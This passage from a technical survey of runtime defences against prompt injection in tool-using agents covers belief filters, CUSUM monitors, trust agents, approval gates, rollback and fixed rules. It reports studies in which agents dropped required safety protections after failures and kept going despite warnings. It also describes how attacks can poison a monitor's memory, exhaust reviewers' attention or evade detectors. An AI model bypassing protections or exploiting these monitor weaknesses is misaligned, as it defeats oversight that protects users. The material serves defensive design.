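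A model with an exposed state handles this better. This example uses the transition probabilities from the four-state example and a text detector that reads only new text. The detector fires on 90% of steps when planted text is present and 2% otherwise. If it fires at the first step, the controller's belief is 35% clean, 49% exposed and 16% compromised. If the assistant tries to pay an unknown account at the next step, which is 45 times as likely from a compromised assistant as from a clean or exposed one, the probability of compromise rises to 91%. If the payment attempt were the first evidence of the session, that probability would be 31%. Later silence from the detector is only weak evidence about the old email, so the probability of exposure does not gradually fall as it does in the two-state model.

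### When steps repeat the same evidence

The update multiplies likelihood ratios across steps, which is correct only if the readings are independent once the state is known. A detector that rereads the whole context at every step violates this assumption. Suppose an oddly worded but harmless email stays in the assistant's context and triggers a weak alert at each of five steps. The controller's belief rises from 0 to 86%, although the last four alerts add no new evidence.

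The simplest remedy is to score only text that has entered the context since the last step. If a detector needs the whole context, the controller can record which passage caused each alert and ignore repeat alerts about that passage. A new tool call that acts on the passage is still new evidence.

Updating the belief takes little computation for a model this small. With four states, the prediction requires 16 multiplications and the correction requires four. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of states, so the network defender in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* uses an approximation called a particle filter. The filter keeps a set of sampled states and estimates each state's probability as the share of samples in that state. The defender then passes its policy a separate belief for each component of the system, because the full list of state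 probabilities would be too long to learn from.

### Running sums

Many monitors keep a running total of suspicion instead of a probability. The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which dates from 1954. With a score $s_t$ at each step and a baseline $k$,

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + s_t - k), \qquad g_0 = 0,$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when $g_t$ passes a threshold. The reset at zero stops a long quiet period from building up credit. In the finance example, without the reset, 20 quiet steps would take the sum so low that it would need about four strong alerts to return to zero.

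If the score is $\ln L$ and the baseline is 0, CUSUM closely resembles the Bayesian update. Both add up log-likelihood ratios and keep the total from falling indefinitely, CUSUM with a hard floor and the Bayesian update with the hazard rate. The four alerts in the table would take the CUSUM total to 1.2, 2.4, 5.4 and 6.6. CUSUM doesn't need a hazard rate, which helps a designer who has no good estimate of one. However, its total is not a probability, so the designer has to set the alarm threshold from the false alarms it causes on clean sessions.

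The choice of baseline matters more in long sessions. With true log-likelihood ratios for the three symbols, a clean assistant lowers the sum by 0.39 per step on average and a compromised one raises it by 0.67. The monitor in *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates at each turn how close a chat model is to complying with a harmful request, converts this risk to log-odds, and subtracts the average for benign conversations. The sum for a clean conversation then has no average drift, and with a floor at zero, its chance fluctuations tend to grow with the square root of the number of steps. This hardly matters in a conversation of about nine turns, as in one of the paper's test sets, but it could produce many false alarms in a session of several hundred.

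Yan and colleagues tested the monitor on three sets of multi-turn jailbreaks, in which a user gradually talks a model out of its refusals. Its alarms came on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied, with false alarms on 6.6% to 8.0% of benign conversations. Five guardrails that judge each turn separately raised their alarms, on average, after the model had complied. When the running sum (CUSUM) is close to the threshold, the monitor also simulates how the conversation might continue. In ablation tests, most of the early warning came from this simulation, and most of the reduction in false alarms came from CUSUM. The figures may not apply to planted emails, because the attacker in these tests is also the user and the monitor needs the hidden activations of a language model.

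*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) proves that weighted averaging is unsuitable for scoring risk over several turns, because twenty readings of 0.3 have the same average as one, and no weighted average can exceed the highest reading. The proposed score instead adds the highest risk, the share of turns that look risky and the variety of attack types. It caught 90.8% of 588 attack conversations and flagged 1.20% of 10,066 benign ones. However, the attack prompts and the benign conversations came from different collections, so some of the separation may reflect differences in style.

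### Memory amplifies a weak signal

*Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, 2026) tested a CUSUM monitor on prompt injections against tool-using agents. A frozen detector scored each event, such as a user message or a tool result. For each run, Corll then computed the highest score and the peak of the running sum, with the median benign score as the baseline.

He measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign case, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

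The first test used 40 benign runs and nine runs with concentrated attacks, in which at least one event looks clearly suspicious. Scoring single events gave an AUC of 0.766. Scoring whole runs by their running sum gave 0.858, a gain of 0.092 with a 95% interval of 0.025 to 0.155. Scoring each run by its highest event score, as a detector without memory does when it raises an alarm whenever one event crosses a threshold, gave 0.828. The running sum's gain over the highest score was 0.031, which was not statistically significant because its interval included zero.

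Accumulation should help more when an attack is slow and every event stays below the alarm threshold. Corll tested one class of such attacks, which aimed to make a coding agent send a repository to an outsider. He compared how much the attack text raised the running sum with how much harmless insertions raised it in benign runs. With four attack cases and six benign ones, the AUC was 0.708, which corresponds to the attack ranking higher in 17 of 24 pairs. The same comparison using the highest score gave 0.417, so a single suspicious event did not explain the result. Still, two of the harmless insertions raised the sum more than two of the attacks did, and Corll gives no confidence interval because an interval from so few cases would cover almost the whole range.

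On a broader class of actions, such as downloading files, the AUC fell to 0.167. This figure is based on three attack cases, none of which raised the running sum. The detector gave nearly every action, hostile or benign, a score of about 0.42, just below the baseline of about 0.43. Even sixty events at 0.42 would add nothing to the sum, whereas six at 0.48 would add about 0.3 without any of them reaching the alarm threshold of 0.50.

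Lowering the baseline didn't help. Across the range Corll tried, from 0.25 to 0.50, the attack text never raised the sum more than the harmless insertions did. At 0.25 the attacked runs had higher sums, but largely because of their length and the actions they already contained, so the monitor would have been detecting long tasks.

Corll concludes that accumulating readings amplifies a weak signal but cannot create one. The odds formula gives the same result, because if every reading is equally likely from a clean and a compromised assistant, every likelihood ratio is 1 and so is their product. If the detectors cannot distinguish a fraudulent payment from a genuine one at any step, a longer memory won't help, and the designer needs a better detector or a fixed rule about payments.

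A running sum can also accumulate signal from harmless activity. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that adds up changes in a model's internal activations as the agent works. Ordinary tool use also changes the activations and so adds to the sum. When the researchers subtracted only the average benign change, the AUC was 0.750. Removing another pattern common in benign runs raised it to 0.912. A controller that sees only detector scores can make a similar correction by setting a separate baseline for each tool, since a payment may normally score higher than a file search. When the sum crosses its threshold, the paper's monitor also identifies the step that contributed most, which would give a human reviewer a sensible place to start.

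Corll also warns against counting repeated runs as independent evidence. Running four models on the same three tasks gives 12 results, but they provide much less information than results from 12 separate tasks because they share the structure of the same three. His repository attacks come from only three tasks. Even if all three ranked above all six benign cases, an exact one-sided test would give a p-value of $1/84$, or about 0.012, and any overlap would weaken the result. The same problem affects a company that estimates its observation model by replaying one planted email a thousand times. It would learn very precisely how the detectors respond to that email, but very little about how they respond to other planted emails.

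### A belief written in words

The belief does not have to be a number. Singh and colleagues, at Fujitsu, let a language model keep it as a written summary. Their trust agent protects a system that answers questions by retrieving documents and images and calling tools. They define the defence as a POMDP whose hidden variable is whether there is malicious intent. Each observation is the item now passing through the system, along with its type and source. The trust agent can approve the item, mitigate it by removing the dangerous part, or refuse and end the task. The objective is

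$$J = J_{\text{util}} - \lambda \sum_{t} J_{\text{viol}}(s_t,a_t),$$

where $J_{\text{util}}$ measures usefulness, $J_{\text{viol}}$ is 1 for a safety violation and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the price of a violation.

At each check, the trust agent updates its summary:

$$\Phi_t = f_\theta(\Phi_{t-1}, o_t).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the summary and $f_\theta$ is one call to GPT-4o. The call receives the previous summary and the new item, and returns a risk score, a decision and a rewritten summary. The summary lists the warning signs so far, the overall threat level and past decisions. Its fixed format keeps its size bounded. Including the full log in the prompt at each check would make the total number of tokens grow with the square of the number of checks.

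The trust agent works at five checkpoints:

1. The user's request
2. The agent's choice of tool
3. Retrieved documents
4. Tool outputs
5. The final answer

Adding checkpoints does not necessarily catch more attacks. Suppose a detector without memory catches 40% of attacks at one checkpoint. Five checkpoints that erred independently would catch 92%. But if the same hostile text reaches the same detector in much the same form each time, either all five checkpoints catch it or none do, and the rate stays at 40%. Singh and colleagues state this as a proposition about perfectly correlated checkpoints. Memory can break the correlation, because a suspicion recorded at one checkpoint can lead the trust agent to reject an item at the next that it would otherwise have approved.

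They tested the system on 43,774 attack cases, with GPT-4o as the protected model:

| Type of attack | Success without the trust agent | Success with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 76.5% | 15.7% | 4.87-fold |
| Text in images, extracted by character recognition | 22.3% | 2.0% | 11.15-fold |
| Images the model reads directly | 10.1% | 5.5% | 1.84-fold |
| Hostile user requests | 59.0% | 4.1% | 14.39-fold |
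| Switching the agent to a wrong tool | 82.1% | 63.5% | 1.29-fold |
| Corrupting the agent's reasoning over several turns | 48.5% | 8.9% | 5.45-fold |

The average reduction is 6.50-fold, but this weights each row equally. Tool switching accounts for 14,400 of the cases, about a third of the total. Across all cases, the success rate falls from roughly 66% to 27%, a reduction of about 2.4-fold.

Tool switching is also the attack most relevant to an assistant that can send messages and make payments. Singh and colleagues say the result is weak because a hostile tool choice can look identical to a legitimate one. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and a written memory is no more useful than a numerical one. They recommend lists of permitted tools, strict checks on tool parameters, and re-running the choice with a changed context.

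To separate the effects of memory and checkpoints, the researchers removed each in turn and repeated the test on poisoned documents. With both, 30.3% of attacks succeeded. Removing memory raised the rate by 26.4 percentage points, to 56.7%. Keeping memory but only the last checkpoint raised it by 13.6 points, to 43.9%.

These comparisons suggest that memory matters, but they have two weaknesses. The full system's success rate on poisoned documents is 15.7% in the main results and 30.3% in these comparisons. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is larger than the measured effect of the extra checkpoints. The researchers also never measured a system with no memory and a single checkpoint, but assigned it 56.7% because their proposition implies that it should match the version with five checkpoints. Their claim that memory and checkpoints together have a larger effect than the sum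 of their separate effects depends on that inferred number.

GPT-4o also served as the trust agent and judged whether each attack had succeeded, except for tool-switching attacks. Any blind spot it has could therefore affect both the defence and the score. The researchers checked 750 judgements by hand and agreed with more than 95% of them, but with only 85% of those on hostile user requests.

The effect on ordinary users is less clear. On 3,610 factual questions, the relevance of the answers stayed at 0.93, and the relevance of the retrieved text fell from 0.88 to 0.87. These questions don't test how often the trust agent would interfere with an unusual but genuine supplier bill. On 100 of these questions, the average response time more than tripled, from 2.59 to 8.64 seconds, mostly because the checks run one after another. Each question also used an estimated 3,500 to 5,000 more input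 tokens and 800 to 1,200 more output tokens. At about 1.2 seconds per check, a 50-step session with two checks per step would take two minutes longer. Running some checks in parallel or skipping low-risk ones might reduce the delay, but Singh and colleagues did not test this.

Attackers can manipulate the summary. Singh and colleagues keep the trust agent's memory and instructions separate from those of the protected agent, but the trust agent's prompt still includes the suspicious item. If a line planted in that item leads the trust agent to write "supplier verified, no further concern", the trust agent will have that note as evidence at every later checkpoint. Their threat model excludes attackers who can inspect the trust agent, and they acknowledge that it may be vulnerable to repeated injection and to prompts optimised against it.

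### An explicit filter outside the model

Chattopadhayay and Halder take the opposite approach. Their Belief-State Engine computes the two-step update in ordinary code, and the language model chooses an action from the resulting probabilities alone, without the history of actions and observations. In their system, the belief is part of the agent and is about the agent's task. In a runtime defence, the controller would hold the belief, and a fixed policy could choose actions in place of the language model.

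A language model combined with the exact filter provably behaves as a policy on beliefs, so two histories with the same belief lead to the same action probabilities. This result fails if the language model also receives the raw history. It assumes that the transition and observation models are correct, and it does not guarantee that the language model chooses good actions.

Their first experiment uses the problem of a tiger behind one of two doors. Each time the agent listens, it hears the correct side with probability 0.85. The reward is −1 for listening, +10 for opening the safe door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. After one reading, opening the door that seems safe has an expected value of −6.5, but after two matching readings it is about +6.7. With the filter, GPT-4o listened 1.45 times on average and chose the safe door in 38 of 40 games. A version that kept its belief as text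 opened a door at once in every game and succeeded in 32, the same number as a version with no belief. The difference is encouraging, but 40 games are few, and the intervals for the average reward overlap. When the researchers reran the filter version on 25 games, it succeeded in 21.

The second experiment is closer to security, although the agent here is the attacker. Six network nodes are each either vulnerable or hardened, which gives $2^6 = 64$ hidden states. A scan misses 15% of vulnerable nodes and wrongly flags 10% of hardened ones, and the agent decides what to scan and what to exploit. The results, averaged over 40 games, do not clearly favour the filter:

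| | No belief | Written belief | Explicit filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff (95% interval) | −5.4 (−17.4 to 7.0) | 7.9 (−5.2 to 21.1) | −2.8 (−16.0 to 10.7) |
| Nodes compromised, out of six | 1.95 | 2.45 | 2.53 |
| Brier score | 0.880 | 0.779 | 0.908 |
| Tokens per game | 16,680 | 17,443 | 23,010 |

The written belief had the best (lowest) Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the truth. But each agent chose its own scans, so the three versions saw different evidence, and the scores don't show which method would draw better conclusions from the same readings. The filter did appear to make decisions more consistent. In 24 pairs of histories that should have produced the same belief, differences in wording changed the written-belief version's choices more often than the filter version's.

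The abstract claims better payoffs and calibration in both experiments, but the second experiment does not support this. The researchers ran only two of six planned comparisons with other methods and three of ten planned ablations. More importantly for runtime defence, the nodes in the second experiment never change state, so the prediction step has no effect and the experiment doesn't test whether the filter can track a sudden compromise.

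### Choosing between a summary and a filter

A written summary can include evidence that no one anticipated. Suppose a supplier's email asks the assistant to keep new bank details confidential until after an audit. If no detector looks for this kind of request, the controller records a step without alerts and slightly lowers its belief that the assistant is compromised. A language model writing a summary could note that the request is odd and connect it with a payment several steps later.

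The filter's advantage is that its output can be read as a probability. If the hazard rate and likelihood ratios are right, about 76% of sessions with a belief of 0.76 are compromised, and the controller can weigh that probability against the costs of holding a payment. The trust agent also returns a risk score between 0 and 1, but Singh and colleagues do not show that it matches actual frequencies. The filter can be miscalibrated too, because errors in the estimated ratios cause errors in the belief.

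Both designs leave records for an auditor, who can recompute a filtered belief from the log of symbols and find the step that raised it. A summary may be easier to read, but the auditor can't derive it from the evidence and may not be able to reproduce it, because commercial language models can give different answers to identical prompts.

The filter also limits what hostile text can do. However an attacker words an email, the controller receives only one of three symbols, and quiet steps cannot push a belief that starts above the 1.3% floor below it. An attacker who keeps every detector quiet can still keep the belief near the floor, but each deception affects only one reading and leaves earlier ones unchanged. By contrast, a single successful injection against the trust agent could erase all the suspicion it had recorded.

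A combination is possible. In a design by Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, a language model reads the evidence and returns a probability $q(s)$ for each hidden state, and a filter outside the model updates the belief:

$$b'(s) = \frac{q(s)^{\eta}\,\bar b(s)}{\sum_{j} q(j)^{\eta}\,\bar b(j)}.$$

The number $\eta$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the model's estimate affects the belief. If the model gives a 90% probability of compromise, its odds are 9 to 1. With $\eta = 1$, the update multiplies the odds of the predicted belief by 9, so a belief of 1% rises to 8.3%. With $\eta = 0.5$, it multiplies them by 3, and the belief rises to 2.9%. The model also writes a rationale, which Dixon keeps for reviewers and leaves out of the calculation.

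The formula can mislead for rare events such as compromises, because it treats $q$ as if the model had started with equal probabilities for every state. Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability of compromise, matching the share of steps that are compromised, and raises it to 10% after reading the bank-details email. The email is then evidence for compromise, with a likelihood ratio of 11, but the formula with $\eta = 1$ treats it as evidence favouring a clean assistant by 9 to 1. The designer has to divide out the model's starting odds, as with any calibrated score. Dixon demonstrates the method on stock-market conditions, so its performance against injections has not been measured, and he chooses $\eta$ by hand.

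No published experiment compares an explicit filter with a written summary on the same attacks against tool-using agents. The explicit filter is the better default for the finance assistant, where decisions involve payments and the number of states is small. A language-model monitor can still supply one of the filter's observations if the designer measures how often the monitor errs on the company's own mail and limits how much any single verdict can change the belief. The person who reviews a held payment can read the monitor's written notes, but the filter does not use them in its next update.

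## Choosing the mitigation actions

After a strong alert at the first step, the finance controller's belief is 17%, which is high enough to justify checking a payment to a new account but not stopping all work. The table compares six mitigations by their effects on current harm, the hidden state, later observations and the user's task.

| Mitigation | Current harm | Hidden state | Later observations | User's task |
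|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Prevents nothing | The usual hazard applies | All detectors keep working | No delay |
| Clean the input | Prevents nothing already under way | Fewer clean assistants become exposed; a compromised one stays compromised | Detectors that score only the cleaned text go quiet | May lose a legitimate request |
| Scope down | Prevents harm through the withdrawn tools | No cure | Checks on the withdrawn tools go quiet | Steps that need those tools stall |
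| Human gate | Prevents harm from the held call if the reviewer rejects it | No cure | Adds the reviewer's verdict | Waits for the reviewer |
| Roll back to a checkpoint | Reverses changes to files and memory, but not sent messages or payments | Returns to the state at the checkpoint, which may already be compromised | Detectors may score the same mail again | Loses the work since the checkpoint |
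| End the session | Prevents further harm in this session | Clears the context, but not notes or files | No more evidence from this session | Stays unfinished |

Refusing a single tool call is the narrowest form of scoping down. Only rollback and ending the session can fix a compromised assistant, and both discard work.

Few products seem to offer the whole range of mitigation actions. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) examines how product teams handle the risks of agents. Of the 35 developers in the study, 7 had built in steps where a user confirms or revises an action, 8 limited which tools were available or how they were used, and 9 controlled access to data and tools.

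### Cleaning the input

Cleaning works best before hostile text enters the context. SafeHarness, a defence by Lin and colleagues, filters the user's request and every tool result. It first strips invisible characters and HTML comments and converts look-alike characters to a standard form. It then searches for known injection phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". If it finds one, a separate language model extracts the factual content and drops commands meant to override the system's behaviour.

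The planted line in the supplier's email is a polite request for invoices "for reconciliation". It would probably match none of the known phrases, so the language model would never examine it. An optional setting sends every text to the language model, but this adds a model call for each one, and the model might also delete a supplier's genuine request to confirm an order.

In the four-state model, cleaning lowers $e$, the chance that hostile text enters the context in a step. If the filter removes 80% of hostile text, $e$ falls from 0.04 to 0.008, and a clean assistant's chance of immediate compromise falls from 1% to 0.2% per step. Cleaning does little for an assistant that has already adopted the instruction, because the instruction may survive in the assistant's own written thoughts. The detectors should score the original text, since the cleaned version no longer contains the evidence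 of an attack.

### Scoping down

A designer has to decide which tools to withdraw first. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) sorts tools into three risk levels by what they do. Low-risk tools only read or search. Medium-risk tools make reversible or limited changes, such as creating a draft. High-risk tools do something irreversible, visible to outsiders or financial, such as sending an email or transferring funds. A finance assistant that loses its high-risk sending tool but can still write drafts remains useful. As the paper notes, its ratings don't capture risky combinations of tools, such as a file search followed by an outside message.

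In *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) describe a controller that grants tools to each agent in a cooperating group, any of which an attacker may have compromised. The controller recomputes permissions at every step. It scores each agent on five layers of trust: the reliability of its statements, cooperative behaviour, adherence to its role, social accountability and institutional governance.

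For each layer, the controller keeps a count $a$ of passed checks and a count $b$ of failed ones. In the simulation, it multiplies both counts by 0.985 at each step, so that old evidence fades. It then adds 1 to $a$ after a pass or 3 to $b$ after a failure, and the trust in that layer is $a/(a+b)$. For an agent that passes 90% of its checks, trust settles at

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 3 \times 0.1} = 0.75.$$

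The controller combines the layers into a single score that depends mostly on the weakest ones. It grants a tool only while the combined score exceeds the tool's threshold and each layer the tool requires exceeds its own threshold. It rechecks these conditions at every step, so it withdraws the tool if trust falls below a threshold and restores it if trust recovers.

Nipu and colleagues simulated an agent that behaves well for 80 steps, then starts making false statements while remaining cooperative. This change lowered its pass rate on the reliability layer from about 90% to 30%, and the controller withdrew the high-risk tool an average of 3.1 steps later. However, three such steps reduce trust in that layer only from 0.75 to about 0.70 under the published update rule. The combined score was therefore probably close to the threshold already, and an honest agent might often lose the tool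 by chance. The paper does not report how often this happens, and the simulation did not include a language model.

A belief can replace the trust score in this scheme. Suppose the finance assistant may make payments while the belief is below 10%, send outside messages while it is below 20%, and search files while it is below 95%. These thresholds are illustrative, and the right ones depend on how harmful each kind of error is. The four alerts in the earlier trace raise the belief to 3%, 13%, 76% and then 92%. The assistant could no longer make payments from step 2 or send outside messages from step 3, but it could still search files at step 4.

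Scoping down an agent's tools limits the damage it can do but doesn't remove a planted instruction it has already adopted. An assistant that adopted such an instruction before losing the message tool can still forward the invoices once the tool is restored.

Withdrawing a tool can also stop the alerts that would have revealed a compromise. Suppose the controller withdraws the message tool when its belief that the assistant is compromised reaches 76%, and ten quiet steps (steps without an alert) follow. The original observation model gives each quiet step a likelihood ratio of 0.56, so the belief falls to about 2% and the controller returns the tool. But if most alerts came from a check on message recipients, a compromised assistant without the message tool will be nearly as quiet as a clean one. If the true ratio is now 0.95, the correct belief after ten quiet steps is still about 69%.

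The controller can avoid this by leaving the tool visible to the assistant and intercepting the calls. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that sensitive tools support a dry run, which shows what a call would do without carrying it out. The assistant's attempts then still reach the detectors. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that a record of a blocked attempt is stronger evidence than a detector's estimate that a text is hostile. This is true only if clean assistants rarely attempt the same action. A blocked attempt to send the whole invoice archive to a stranger is therefore strong evidence of compromise, unlike a blocked message to a new accountant.

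### What an agent does after a block

Agents often respond to a failed or refused call by looking for another way to finish the task. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects security. Without planting any instructions, they made protective services fail, such as the backup before a file change, the scan before an upload or the access check before a database query. They then examined the files, uploads and queries to see whether the agent had continued without the protection.

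In the first experiment, seven language models worked through 12 task templates in 756 runs. When failures targeted protective services, agents dropped a protection after a failure in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%). When failures occurred at random points, they did so in 9 of 247 runs (3.6%), partly because random failures hit a protective service less often. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still completed the task, so an employee who looked only at the result would not have noticed the dropped protection. Agents also operated without a required protection in 84 of 251 runs with no failures.

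A clear warning did not reliably stop the agents. In 68 runs of a second experiment, they continued with the unprotected operation even after a verification tool correctly reported that the protection was missing.

In most of these runs, agents faced broken tools rather than a controller's refusal. Ma and colleagues came closer to testing refusals in a third experiment, with 864 runs and four models. They compared an undefended agent with two versions of a gate that refused unprotected operations. One version gave a generic refusal, while the other also explained what was missing and how to obtain it. The agents had the same tools in all three conditions. All 97 losses of protection occurred without the gate, as expected if agents could not bypass it.

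When the protective services failed, the explanation helped some models complete many more tasks. GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks after generic refusals and 21 of 33 with guidance. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. Qwen Plus gained less, and DeepSeek V4 Pro completed nearly all its tasks even without guidance. A refusal to the finance assistant should therefore state the missing condition, for example that the account number must match the supplier register. The designer must also consider what an attacker could learn from such messages.

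The results also affect the observation model. Both clean and compromised assistants may try to share an invoice by link after the gate refuses to let them email it, so the designer has to measure how often each does this. The gate should cover every tool that can produce the forbidden effect, since blocking email alone leaves link sharing available.

### The human gate as a barrier and as evidence

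A reviewer who rejects a harmful call prevents the harm. The verdict is also evidence about whether the assistant is compromised, and its strength depends on how often the reviewer errs. Suppose the reviewer rejects 90% of harmful calls and 2% of legitimate ones. If a compromised assistant's held calls were always harmful and a clean assistant's never were, a rejection would have a likelihood ratio of $0.90/0.02 = 45$ and an approval a ratio of $0.10/0.98 \approx 0.10$. A rejection would then raise the belief that the assistant is compromised from 17% to 90%, and an approval would lower it from 17% to 2%.

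However, the reviewer judges only the call, and a compromised assistant still does some of the employee's genuine work. If half of its held calls are legitimate, the reviewer rejects $0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 46\%$ of all its held calls. A rejection then raises the belief that the assistant is compromised to 82%, while an approval lowers it only to 10%. A controller that treated every approved supplier bill as proof of a clean assistant would lower this belief much too quickly.

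An approval should cover only the call the reviewer saw. Ma and colleagues tested this with scripted cases, including payments. When a fee changed from 20 to 21, their system required a new approval, even though the new fee was within the permitted limit. They also tested operations whose authorisation had expired or changed after planning. A version that rechecked authorisation just before each operation rejected all 112 operations, while a version without this check rejected none.

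### Fatigue, spamming and approval budgets

Reviewers become less careful as requests accumulate, and an attacker can exploit this by having the agent ask repeatedly. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* simulates both effects with 13 tasks and 12 tools. In its model, the probability that a reviewer catches a harmful call is

$$h = 0.9 \times \max(0.3,\ 1 - 0.3L) \times 0.93^{k},$$

where $L$ is the average number of approval requests per legitimate task and $k$ counts earlier attack attempts and earlier requests in the same episode. With $L = 0.57$, the reviewer catches about 75% of harmful calls at first and 36% when $k$ reaches ten.

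The simulated attacker controls the model completely and keeps trying different calls. When no fixed rules blocked any of these calls, the attacker got a severe action past the reviewer in every episode. Even with a reviewer who never tired, the attacker succeeded in 92.6% of episodes. Repetition alone explains a result of this size, because a reviewer who misses 10% of harmful calls has about a 93% chance of approving at least one out of 25.

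An approval budget limits this attack by automatically denying further requests after a set number in one episode. Without other fixed rules, it had these effects in the simulation:

| Requests allowed per episode | Episodes with a severe action | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 99.5% |

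The legitimate tasks needed only one to three tool calls. A finance assistant that pays five new suppliers in one session needs a larger budget, which also gives an attacker more attempts. An attacker could also use up the budget and leave the genuine payments without a reviewer. The controller could instead treat each rejection as evidence of an attack and end the session when the belief is high enough.

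The same simulation tests policies for choosing which calls need approval. Taint tracking marks data from untrusted sources and carries the mark to anything derived from that data. The study uses a coarse version that marks the whole session as tainted once the agent reads untrusted content. In tainted sessions, even moderately risky calls need approval. Applied after a strict set of fixed rules, this policy reduced the attacker's success from 23.1% to 8.7% of episodes, with 0.57 approval requests per legitimate task. Requiring approval for only the most severe calls gave no further protection, because the fixed rules had already blocked every harmful call of that kind.

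These findings about reviewers, budgets and taint come entirely from simulation. The researchers assumed the formula for fatigue and did not test approval or taint tracking with real people or a real language model. Session-level taint would also be of limited use to the finance assistant, because it reads outside mail almost constantly. A belief can distinguish an ordinary supplier email from one that triggered a strong alert.

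### Approving data instead of each call

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an agent that reduces the number of requests by letting a person approve data. Prudentia builds on FIDES, an earlier system that labels data as trusted or untrusted and stores untrusted tool results in variables whose contents the planning model can't see. The model can open a variable, but doing so makes the model's context untrusted, and later actions with consequences may then need approval.

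Prudentia gives the planning model these rules so that it can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. When the model needs to read untrusted data, it can prompt the user to endorse that data as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a to-do list of ten items. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving each of the ten resulting actions.

They measured the human load on AgentDojo by counting the interventions needed across all successfully completed tasks. The figures are averages over five repetitions with the o4-mini model:

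| System | Interventions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | 36.8 | 75.7% |
| Prudentia | 19.2 | 73.2% |

Prudentia therefore needed about 1.9 times fewer interventions. With o3-mini, it needed up to 2.9 times fewer than a basic agent that asked before every action with consequences, and it completed 59.1% of tasks with no intervention, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the basic agent. The researchers ran the tasks without attacks or human participants and assumed that a person would approve every request, so the results measure how often Prudentia asks but not how well people answer.

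Each endorsement is riskier than a single approval. If the planted line is near the bottom of a long email, the employee may endorse the whole email without noticing the line. Prudentia lets an agent whose context is still trusted send data out without further approval, so the assistant could then forward the invoices. For a finance office, endorsement suits short documents from known senders, and messages sent outside the office with attachments should still need their own approval.

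### Rollback and staged degradation

Once an attack seems likely, SafeHarness can undo the agent's recent changes. It takes periodic snapshots of the files and the agent's stored memory, and records the length of the execution history. If a language-model judge attributes a proposed call to an injection, the system blocks the call and restores the latest snapshot. Including the memory in the snapshot prevents a planted note from surviving the rollback.

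The latest snapshot may be too recent to undo an attack. If the finance assistant reads the planted mail at step 3 and the system takes a snapshot at step 5, a rollback at step 7 returns to a point after the assistant read the mail. Restoring files also doesn't remove the mail from the model's context, and the published pseudocode has no separate step that does.

A snapshot taken when suspicion was low may still be unsafe. In the earlier trace, the controller's belief that the assistant was compromised was 3% after the first alert and 92% after the fourth. Applying Bayes' rule to all four alerts gives a 66% probability that the assistant was already compromised at the end of step 1, because an early compromise would also explain the later alerts. A rollback to that point would therefore restore a compromised assistant about two times in three, even if it also restored the context. The controller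 should use the later evidence to update its earlier beliefs before choosing a checkpoint.

SafeHarness also reduces the agent's permissions in stages. Level 0 allows every tool. Level 1 removes destructive tools, level 2 also removes network tools, level 3 also removes tools that execute code, and level 4 allows only reading. An "unsafe" verdict raises the level by one. A confirmed attack does the same and also triggers a rollback. After a set number of consecutive safe actions, for example five, the level falls by one.

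This order may not suit every company. At level 1, the finance assistant has lost its destructive tools but may still be able to email invoices to an outsider. A fixed count of safe actions also does not account for how strong the earlier evidence was. With the original observation model, five quiet steps reduce a belief of 76% to about 16%, which is still too high to restore payments under the thresholds above. If scoping down has stopped a detector from firing, the correct belief is higher than 16%.

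For a single agent running DeepSeek-Chat, SafeHarness reduced the attack success rate from 49.2% to 26.4%, while task completion fell only from 95.3% to 94.3%. When a second agent criticised the first, attack success fell from 39.4% to 20.2%, but task completion fell from 86.5% to 77.9%. The tests used simulated tools and a language-model judge. They measured all of SafeHarness's defences together, so the contribution of rollback is unknown.

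Rollback can't recall a payment or a message once it has been sent, but a company can delay sending it to leave time to cancel. If outgoing mail waits in a queue for ten minutes and payments leave at the end of the day, the controller can cancel them when later steps raise its belief that the agent is under attack. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, also includes staged execution and compensating actions among its safeguards.

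### Fixed rules that no belief can override

Some actions are too dangerous to allow or block based on an estimated probability. A rule against payments to unregistered accounts, for example, still works when an attacker evades every detector. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* bases its defence on the principle that it doesn't matter how persuasive the injected text is if the agent can't produce the harmful effect. The ClawSentry gateway, described by Wang and colleagues, applies a similar rule before it computes its risk score, rating a highly dangerous tool "critical" if it is aimed at credentials or system files.

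*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* tests fixed rules with real language models as well as in simulation. Each defence faced 156 attack episodes with each of two small open-weights models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The strictest monitor permits only calls that the user's request authorises. With this monitor, the 1.5B model proposed the attacker's call in 64% of episodes and the 7B model in 84%, but the attacks succeeded in only 1.3% and 7.7% of episodes, respectively. All the successful attacks made the agent write false information into a report that it was allowed to write, and a rule about permitted actions can't detect false content.

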